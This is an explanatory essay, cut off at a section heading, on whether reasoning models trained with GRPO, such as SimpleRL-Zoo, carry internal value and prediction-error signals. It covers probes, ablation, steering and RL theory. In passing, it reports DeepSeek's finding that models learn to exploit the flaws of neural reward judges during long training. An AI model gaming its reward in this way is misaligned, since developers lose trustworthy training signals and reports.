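# Do reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning develop internal reward signals?

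## Reward, value and prediction error in a model that reasons in writing

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a checker scores the finished attempt, and training adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The SimpleRL-Zoo models, a family of open models that learned mathematical reasoning this way, received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

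In animals, the activity of some brain cells follows the reward the animal expects, and the activity of others follows the difference between that and the reward it receives. These quantities correspond to value and prediction error in reinforcement learning theory. GRPO, the training method behind SimpleRL-Zoo, never requires a reasoning model to predict its own score, but *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that small groups of units carry both quantities, and calls them "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". Whether that is right depends a good deal on how these terms are defined.

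### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, which gives each action its probability in each state. Xu and colleagues write the state after $t$ steps as $s_t$, the chosen token as $a_t$, and the new state as $s_{t+1} = s_t \oplus a_t$, where $\oplus$ appends the token to the text. The draw is the only source of chance, unlike in robotics, where the world may also respond unpredictably to an action. One complete run from problem to answer is a rollout. Because the draws are random, the same model can solve a problem on one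 rollout and fail on the next.

At each token, the network computes one vector per layer, with each layer building on the one below. The hidden state $h(s_t, l)$ is the vector at layer $l$ after the text $s_t$. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama 3 70B, an open model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each vector. A "neuron" here is one of those numbers. Hidden states are the natural place to look for an estimate of success because they can draw on the vectors at earlier tokens and the model computes the next token from them.

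### Value and prediction error

Write $r$ for the reward that the finished answer will earn. The value of a state is the reward to expect from there on:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid s_t\,]$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, this expectation is the probability that the model, continuing from this text, ends with a correct answer. Value depends on the policy as well as the text, so the same half-finished proof might have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one. Value exists whether or not anything inside the network represents it. Anyone can estimate it by having the model finish the same partial solution many times and taking the fraction of correct answers. With sixteen completions and a true value of 0.5, this estimate has a standard error of 0.125. The question is whether the network's hidden states carry an estimate of $V$ during a single run, without this sampling.

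The prediction error, also called the temporal-difference or TD error, is any reward just received plus the value now, minus the value one step earlier:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. In the simplest case, $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer is worth the same after 2,000 tokens as after 200.

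Suppose a model is working on an algebra problem that it solves half the time. Its opening lines set up the right equation, and its chance of success rises to 0.7. Then it gets a sign wrong, and the chance drops to 0.2. It corrects the error in the next lines, and the chance rises to 0.8. The model gives its answer, and the checker marks it correct.

| Point in the solution | Value | Reward received | Prediction error |
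|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | | |
| Equation set up | 0.7 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Sign error | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Error corrected | 0.8 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Answer marked correct | 0 (nothing left to earn) | 1 | +0.2 |

The errors add up to 0.5, which is the reward minus the first value. The sum equals this difference whatever the values are, because each value in between is added once and subtracted once. If the checker had marked the answer wrong, the last error would have been −0.8 and the sum −0.5.

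The model receives no reward while it is reasoning, so every prediction error before the last is only a change in estimated value. This makes "reward prediction error" a slightly misleading name for what happens in the middle of a chain of thought.

Another property of exact values that matters for experiments is that the possible next errors from any state average to zero, because the current value already includes any expected change in the chance of success. So nobody can forecast the direction of an error before the step that causes it, and calculating the error afterwards requires a comparison with an earlier point in the text. A network might therefore carry a good running estimate of value without carrying a prediction error.

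### The dopamine comparison

Much of the vocabulary comes from experiments on monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) sets out to explain experiments in which a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and got a drop of fruit juice for it. Early in training, most dopamine neurons (midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine) fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst after the light instead, and the juice no longer produced one. When the light came on but no juice followed, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. The formula reproduces all of these results if the juice is worth 1. Unexpected juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. Once the monkey has learned to expect juice after the light, value rises from 0 to 1 when the light comes on, which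 is also an error of +1. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and its absence produces an error of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The burst at the light is the closest parallel to a prediction error partway through a model's solution, because it reflects a change in value before any reward has come.

Neuroscientists still argue about how fully the theory explains dopamine. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes dopamine cells in mice that respond to visual cues or movement, and a rival account in which dopamine prompts an animal to look back for the cause of a meaningful event. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* finds that dopamine responses only partly reflect prediction error. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports evidence for the theory from mouse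 experiments in which a loop of just two cell types computes something close to a TD error. The rival account's proposer says these experiments do not rule that account out. Xu and colleagues offer their names as an analogy to a theory that is still being revised. Schultz and colleagues proposed that the dopamine signal both changes the strength of synapses, so that later predictions improve, and influences the immediate choice of action. But a language model's weights stay fixed while it writes a solution, so a prediction error inside it could only influence what it writes next.

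### What "without explicit reward" means

SimpleRL-Zoo training does involve a reward. "Without explicit reward" means that no score arrives during the reasoning and that the final score never enters the model's input, on that attempt or any later one. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual order, in which a verifier scores the finished solution and the training procedure then updates the policy. The score, a 1 or 0, affects the model only through a small change in its weights. After training there may be no verifier at all, and the network runs in the same way. Any estimate of success must therefore rest on the text itself, for instance on the type of problem or on whether two calculations agree.

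In two related experiments, the model could read its scores in the text. Demircan and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a small text game. In each of 30 episodes the model chose left or right twice, and the prompt reported what the choices had earned. They found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the TD error of a standard learning algorithm. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph and the user answers +1 or −1. They ran Qwen3-8B over these conversations and computed the average change in its hidden states from before to after a paragraph satisfied the rule, which gave them a direction. A network that tracks scores it can read may not be able to forecast a score it will never receive, although Jiang and colleagues also tested their direction on mathematics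 problems with no feedback in the text.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The claim that a model has an internal reward signal may mean only that an observer can read value from the hidden state, that is, predict better than chance whether the solution will be correct. This is a weak claim, because a network that solves problems computes many things related to success, and an observer could combine them into a forecast even if the network never does.

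A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that something it does later, such as going back over a line, would change if the estimate changed.

Showing that reinforcement learning created the signal requires a comparison with the base model, the network when it had only been trained to predict text. Demircan and colleagues stress that their TD-like features arose in a model trained only to predict the next token. Finding such a signal in a reasoning model therefore does not show that reinforcement learning created it, since the training may have sharpened a signal that was already present.

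The final claim is that the signal should be called a reward and not just a forecast of reward. Schultz's review *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015) defines rewards by what they do: they produce learning, attract approach and choice, and can evoke positive emotion. By the test of choice, an estimate of success would count as reward only if the network tended to pick options because they raised that estimate. One result from Jiang and colleagues suggests that it does not. When they raised the signal on one of several words in a user's list, the model did not pick that word more often. They take this to mean that the signal reflects confidence in the work under way and not the appeal of the word.

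### Probes, AUC, ablation and steering

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read some property from a network's hidden states while the network stays fixed. To probe for value, they run the model on many problems, save the hidden state at a chosen token, label it with the outcome, fit the probe on some of the problems and test it on others. If the probe predicts well on the test problems, the hidden states contain the information in a form the probe can extract. This result is hard to interpret without controls. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes probes that extracted significant information even from randomised networks, and complex probes that may have memorised their training labels. One control is to train the probe on scrambled labels as well and count only how much better it scores with the real ones.

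Even a well-controlled probe leaves open whether the model depends on what the probe finds, a point that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeat in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that gave wrong answers on trials where its final layer contained the right ones. When the model answered wrongly, a probe on that layer recovered the right answer 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

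Researchers often grade a value probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe gives a random success a higher number than a random failure. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. AUC measures only the order of the numbers, so a probe that gave 0.9 to every success and 0.8 to every failure would score 1 despite being badly wrong about the failures. A probe that estimates value perfectly can also score well below 1. If half the problems in a test have a true value of 0.8 and half 0.2, a probe that reported these values exactly would reach an AUC of only 0.80, because chance in the sampling also affects which attempts succeed. If a test mixes easy and hard problems, a probe can do well by recognising the hard ones, with no information about how the solution is going.

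Ablation tests whether a model depends on part of its hidden state. Researchers set that part to zero, or remove one direction from the hidden state, and see what gets worse. When Demircan and colleagues switched off their single TD-like feature, the model played the game significantly worse. Switching off the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the TD error did not make the model's choices less similar to those of the learning algorithm. This comparison is needed because ablation can hurt performance even if the model doesn't use the signal being tested. The same coordinates may serve other functions, or zero may be a value that later layers never normally receive. Xu and colleagues warn that the neurons they zeroed may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the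 information elsewhere.

Steering adds to the hidden state instead of removing from it. Jiang and colleagues changed every token's vector at layer 21 of Qwen3-8B by the rule

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha \hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is their value direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. On competition mathematics problems a positive push made the model backtrack less, and a negative push made it backtrack more. A positive push also produced more "yes" answers when they asked whether a partial solution would turn out correct, and fewer when they asked whether it would be incorrect, so the direction does more than favour the word "yes". Steering of this kind shows that a direction can change behaviour. It does not settle what the direction stands for, since a general tendency to press on without checking might produce much the same pattern. A strong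 push can also carry the hidden state to places it never reaches by itself, and an effect found there is poor evidence that the network's own, smaller movements along that direction do any work.

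## How SimpleRL-Zoo and similar models are trained

### From DeepSeek-R1 to SimpleRL-Zoo

Before 2025, developers usually fine-tuned a base model on worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning. The report *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. The company named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and researchers now call the method zero RL training.

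The training problems had answers that a program could check. In mathematics, a response earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. Responses that put their reasoning between the required tags earned a separate reward of equal weight. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges' flaws during long training. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew much longer, and the model began to recheck its work. One intermediate version interrupted a derivation to remark on an "aha moment", and the phrase became a name for the appearance of self-checking during training.

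The better-known DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a mix of methods, including fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. The smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside it were trained on a larger model's reasoning, so an internal signal in one of them is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a base model.

DeepSeek-V3-Base was also far larger than the open models most researchers could train. In March 2025, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported zero RL training on ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The training used the same algorithm as DeepSeek, with an even simpler reward. Both projects are old by the field's standards, but the SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints (saved copies of the trained networks) remain useful for studying what this kind of training does.

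### One step of GRPO

The algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In SimpleRL-Zoo, each step starts with 1,024 problems. The current model writes eight responses to each one, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. A rule-based checker then gives every response a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Within each group of eight, the training program computes how much better or worse each response did than the group as a whole:

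$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

This is the advantage of response $i$. Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Some versions of the formula divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives 0.463 here and advantages slightly closer to zero.

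| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

A lone correct answer to a hard problem strongly affects the model's update, as does a lone wrong answer to an easy one. When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem on that step. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

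The program then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to increase this objective, shown here for a single problem:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|} \sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \min\left[\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now assigns to token $t$ of that response, divided by the probability it assigned when it generated the token. The ratio starts at 1 and changes because the training program updates the weights several times, each time on a different part of the batch, before it collects new responses.

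The "clip" operation limits how far one batch can move the policy. SimpleRL-Zoo sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2. For a token that had a probability of 0.30 when the model wrote it, raising the probability improves the objective only up to 0.36 if the response was correct, and lowering it helps only down to 0.24 if the response was wrong. The last term penalizes drift from a fixed reference copy of the model. This penalty is very weak in SimpleRL-Zoo, with $\beta$ set to 0.0001 for models up to 14 billion parameters and 0.001 for larger ones.

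Zeng and colleagues made one change to DeepSeek's formula. The original averages over the tokens in each response and then over the responses, which creates a length bias. A token in a 4,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 400-token wrong answer. The SimpleRL-Zoo version averages over all the tokens together, which gives each token equal weight.

The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ has no token index, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in a correct response, including those of a false start that the model later abandoned, and lowers the probability of every token in a wrong response, including those of steps that were right. GRPO can still reinforce useful steps, but only statistically. A useful step appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones, so over many thousands of responses the updates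 add up to raise its probability.

### PPO and the critic

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is the older method from which GRPO took the clipped update. It gets its advantages from a critic, usually a second network about as large as the policy, which estimates the value at every token. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the reward that the response finally earns. The program turns the critic's estimates into prediction errors and adds up those that follow a token:

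$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_{t+1} + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+2} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+3} + \dots$$

In this sum, $\delta_{t+1}$ is the prediction error immediately after the model chooses token $a_t$, and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change in estimated value counts. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus the estimated value just before the token.

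*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) shows why prediction errors can be used to estimate a token's advantage, which is the expected reward after choosing the token minus the expected reward before. If the critic is exact, the immediate prediction error equals the advantage on average. Otherwise, the critic's mistakes carry over into the prediction error. A higher $\lambda$ makes the estimate depend less on the critic but adds more random variation from one response to the next.

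The algebra solution from the previous section shows how GRPO differs from PPO. Its value started at 0.5, rose to 0.7, fell to 0.2 after a sign error, and recovered to 0.8, and the final answer was correct. Suppose that four of the eight responses in its group were correct, and that PPO has an exact critic with $\gamma = 1$.

| Part of the solution | GRPO | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
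| Setting up the equation | +1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Making the sign error | +1 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Correcting it | +1 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Giving the answer | +1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Only PPO with a low $\lambda$ discourages the sign error in this response, but it needs a critic that judges unfinished solutions correctly. DeepSeek's stated reasons for not using a critic are that it adds a great deal of memory and computation and that it is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long reasoning makes the critic even harder to train, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written, so a partial response is a poor guide to the outcome.

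This second argument matters for the search for an internal signal, because a model that reliably catches its own sign errors loses little value when it makes one. The prediction errors in its reasoning should therefore be small. But the exact value is still well defined, and the model's hidden states may still contain it even if it is hard to train a separate network to estimate it.

DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on the MATH benchmark, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default, but came close to it at $\lambda = 1$. At 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of only 0.006 in the sum, so the sum depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates for the tokens in between. Zeng and colleagues tried both algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of their models, and found similar final accuracy, with GRPO slightly ahead. Token-by-token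 value estimates therefore seem to have brought little benefit on single-turn mathematics.

GRPO estimates value only by averaging the rewards of a group of responses to the same problem, and the training program computes that average outside the network. The average is a rough estimate of the value at the start of the response. For a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, the average of eight rewards has a standard error of about 0.15. The program does not estimate value at any later point in the solution, and the model neither receives the average nor has to predict it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group average with a probe on the model's own hidden states.

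### Training of this kind in 2026

GRPO is still widely used, often as one stage of a longer process. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models for different fields, each fine-tuned on examples and then trained with GRPO at settings close to DeepSeek's earlier ones. DeepSeek merged more than ten of these specialists into a single model by training that model to match their token probabilities on text it had generated. Simple rules or test cases score answers to tasks that are easy to check, and a language model scores the rest using written criteria.

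Critics are also being used again, mainly for tasks in which a model acts over many turns with tools. GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in each group, which on such tasks can take far longer than the rest. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one response per problem and a trained critic. This method was part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it raised a smaller model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved form of GRPO.

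The advantage may depend on the task. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and, separately, with a lighter version of Hou and colleagues' method that starts with an untrained critic. On competition mathematics, GRPO led by 11.1 percentage points after 200 steps and by 1.7 after 500. On mathematics with a Python tool, it led by 6.0 points after 100 steps but trailed by 1.4 after 500. Bai and colleagues attribute much of the early gap to the critic, which at first predicted rewards worse than a constant guess would have. The critic began as a copy of the policy with a new output for value. Its need for further training shows only that the new output could not yet extract value from the copied network, not whether the network already contained that information.

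### The SimpleRL-Zoo models

Six of the ten base models are Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Five of these are general models, and the sixth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialises in mathematics. The other four are Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, and two Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues took all the training problems from two public collections, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5). They made three sets of about 8,000 problems each. The easy set combined GSM8K with level 1 of MATH, the medium set covered levels 1 to 4, and the hard set covered levels 3 to 5.

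Matching the difficulty of the training problems to the model was critical. Mistral-7B did progressively worse as the problems got harder. On the hard set, its responses grew longer with no gain in accuracy, and training broke down. This may be because a model that almost never succeeds produces groups with no correct answer, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. Training Qwen2.5-7B on easier problems, by contrast, lowered its accuracy, and on the easiest set its responses became shorter. With Mistral-Small-24B, groups of four or fewer responses made training unstable, while groups of 32 gave an average accuracy about 6 points higher than groups of eight after 100 steps.

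The reward depended only on the final answer, not on format. Zeng and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that gave −1 to any response whose answer was not in a box as instructed, so a correct answer outside the box scored lower than a wrong answer inside it. Under this rule, Llama-3.1-8B, which at first followed such instructions poorly, wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could follow the rule from the start, but later in training it lost accuracy and its chains of thought became much shorter.

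SimpleRL-Zoo also tested the older order of training by fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on general instruction data before reinforcement learning. Average accuracy after reinforcement learning was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 38.9% with 200 steps of fine-tuning, and 34.0% with 4,000 steps.

The table gives each model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, before and after training.

| Base model | Training set | Before (%) | After (%) |
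|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | Easy | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium | 12.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard | 18.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard | 37.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | 43.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | 45.9 | 61.9 |

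Every model improved, but better reasoning may not explain all of the gains. Mistral-Small-24B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 31.7% to 78.8% after training on 8,000 problems, all in mathematics. Those problems can hardly have taught it so many facts about other subjects. Much of the increase probably came from answering questions in a usable form, and the same may be true of part of the gain in mathematics. Base models sometimes fail because they don't stop writing or don't state an answer, so a probe that predicts a base model's success may partly be predicting whether it avoids these failures. Zeng and colleagues argue from tests with many attempts per problem that training also improves the reasoning itself, but other researchers dispute that such training adds abilities.

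### Longer responses and self-checking

Responses became longer in nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 in 80 training steps. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens of text and already did well on the training problems. But length alone is a poor sign of better reasoning. Many of Mistral-7B's responses reached the length limit, and Zeng and colleagues found that they contained incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

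To see what the models were doing with the extra tokens, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, look for four behaviours in responses to olympiad problems: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach after finding an error), setting subgoals, and going through cases one by one. They preferred this to counting words such as "wait" and "recheck". In DeepSeek-Math-7B, the count of such words barely changed during training, while the behaviours GPT-4o identified became clearly more frequent. When the researchers read the responses themselves, they found checks and changes of approach that used none of the listed words.

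The changes varied widely between model families. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50%. After training, the model would substitute a solution back into the original equation and, if it failed, try another possibility. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and working through cases became about three to four times as common. The two smallest Qwen models mainly learned to set subgoals, which they did four to five times as often as before, with smaller increases in verification. Mistral-7B showed little of any of these behaviours at any stage.

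Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already checked and revised their work often when training began, and training changed this very little. Zeng and colleagues attribute the early self-checking to the large amount of text written by other models in Qwen2.5's original training data. They warn that Qwen2.5, the starting point for most open attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result, may not be representative of base models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base also included web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, along with a good deal of written-out reasoning. Self-checking in a model after zero RL training therefore does not prove that the reinforcement learning created it.

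### Why these checkpoints suit the question

Researchers need a model's weights to read and alter its hidden states, and they can download the weights of both these models and their base models. No fine-tuning took place between the base model and reinforcement learning, so any difference between a base model and its trained version comes from one short, well-documented process. The two networks have the same number of layers and the same number of coordinates in each layer, so researchers can run the same probe or ablation on both.

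The reward makes it unusually clear what a probe should predict, and a researcher can label new responses with the same kind of checker used in training. If there had been a format reward, the value would also have depended on the probability that the model followed instructions.

SimpleRL-Zoo models were trained without a critic, which removes another explanation for a value signal. Some implementations of PPO attach the critic to the policy network as an extra output, and training that output can train their shared layers to encode value estimates. DeepSeek-V4's training raises a similar problem, because the network that writes the responses also learns to judge them. A SimpleRL-Zoo model had neither kind of training, so any estimate of success it carries must come from either its original training on text or learning to get more answers right.

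The choice of base model affects how easily these two sources can be told apart. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B often showed the behaviour that an estimate of success might support, so a signal in the trained model could easily predate that training. Mistral-Small-24B offers a sharper contrast because it began with almost no verification. However, its base model may still have carried an estimate of success that had no visible effect on its behaviour.

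## Three views of what the network learns, and the theory behind them

GRPO doesn't train a model to predict its own score, so expecting the network to contain an estimate of value requires a reason. One proposed reason is that a policy can't become very good without such an estimate. Another is that the base model already has one, because predicting text about problem-solving involves anticipating how attempts turn out. Reinforcement learning would then only select or strengthen it. Sceptics can answer that a policy doesn't need an estimate of value, and that probes detect something correlated with success, such as the difficulty of the question.

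Mixtures of these views are also possible. A network might learn a rough estimate from text and refine it during reinforcement learning, or it might have a real estimate for some problems and only a measure of difficulty for others.

### What a policy reveals about value

Xu and colleagues take their motivation from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the action value, the reward to expect after choosing token $a$ in state $s$. In each state, the best policy maximises

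$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - \tau \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The second term is the bonus, and the temperature $\tau$ sets its size. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

Now take logarithms and write $V^*(s)$ for $\tau$ times the logarithm of the denominator:

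$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

$V^*$ is the "soft" value, which counts future bonuses as well as reward, so it is not quite the probability of a correct answer. But the formula relates a policy's behavior to its expected performance. Xu and colleagues infer that a capable policy may implicitly encode information about value, though they offer this as motivation rather than proof.

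The inference has a gap. Suppose a model must choose between two tokens, once when its solution is going well and once when it is going badly.

| | Action values | Probabilities at τ = 0.1 | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going well | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Going badly | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.31 |

The probabilities are identical. An observer could work out from them that one token is better by 0.2, but not whether the solution is likely to succeed. The policy determines the advantages but not the level of value. A network could therefore produce exactly the right probabilities by comparing its options, without computing how good any of them is.

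### Language models as Q-functions

The gap is smaller for a whole response than for a single choice, because the value after one token is the starting point for the next. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) works this out for language models. A language model computes a score for each possible token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the same exponential formula as above. One can therefore treat the logits as action values, and the paper concludes that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

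The phrase "some reward" makes the claim weak, because even a model that produces gibberish is optimal for a reward that favours that gibberish. Also, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, adding the same number to every logit at one position changes the supposed value without changing the probabilities.

A more informative result needs a stronger assumption, namely that training has found the best possible trade-off between earning reward and staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In zero RL training, the reference would be the base model. If $\beta$ is the weight on staying close, then

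$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The reward is zero in the middle of a response, so the right-hand side is the change in soft value, a soft version of the prediction error. An observer with both models could therefore track how value changes through a solution by comparing the models' token probabilities. The starting value can then be calculated from the final reward, because the left-hand sides add up to the reward minus the starting value.

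Rafailov and colleagues tried the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts using pairs of better and worse summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary and the seniority of the position. The comparison of probabilities singled out the altered words, although the training had only ranked whole summaries. They present this single example as an early sign.

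The assumption fails badly for SimpleRL-Zoo. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, it implies that a sign error that lowered the soft value by 0.5 would be about $e^{5000}$ times less likely in the trained model than in the base model. No real training run comes close to such an optimum. Xu and colleagues also tested the log-ratio by using it to choose among four candidate next steps on 500 competition problems. Averaged over three models, accuracy was 63.5% with the log-ratio and 66.1% with random choice.

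Calculating even a perfect log-ratio requires both the trained model and the base model. The trained model doesn't compute the base model's probabilities while it reasons, so a prediction error that an observer can calculate from the two models may not exist inside either one.

Hidden states may also be a better place to look than output probabilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of reward model trained from the same starting networks on the same data. One took its reward from the log-ratio, the other from a linear readout of the hidden state. The log-ratio depended more on the particular words used and usually did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. But it did as well or better when they moved from general conversation to mathematics and code.

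### Choosing when to check

A better argument for an internal estimate is that a reasoning model has to decide when to check its work. Suppose it has reached a result that is right with probability $p$, and it can either answer now or check first. Suppose also that a check corrects a wrong result 30% of the time and makes a right one wrong 5% of the time. Answering now succeeds with probability $p$, and checking first succeeds with probability $0.95p + 0.3(1-p)$, so checking is better whenever $p$ is below about 0.86. A policy that makes this choice well behaves differently above and below that threshold, so its hidden state must differ too. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to drop an approach or start again.

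Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves general results of this kind, and they do not require the agent to be optimal. The basic case is a bet between two options whose chances of success add up to 1. Let $m$ be the distance of these chances from one half, $w$ the probability that the agent picks the worse option, and $\delta$ its regret, meaning the fraction of the achievable success that it loses. Then

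$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}$$

If one option succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, an agent that loses only 3% of the achievable success picks the worse option just 4% of the time. To choose this well across many situations, the agent needs internal states that separate the situations favouring one option from those favouring the other.

But the theorems cover only distinctions that the task tests, and mathematics with a 0-or-1 reward may test this one only weakly. In the example above, a model that always checks loses about 3% of the achievable success when $p$ is 0.95, while one that never checks loses 20% when $p$ is 0.5. Always checking once is therefore nearly as good as judging well when to check. SimpleRL-Zoo training doesn't penalize extra tokens until a response reaches its length limit, and it doesn't reward admitting doubt.

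The choice also requires only one bit of information, not a graded estimate. The network might get that bit from a local sign, such as two calculations that disagree. I expect that training that penalised long responses or confident errors would push the network harder towards learning a real estimate.

 

### What the prediction of text supplies

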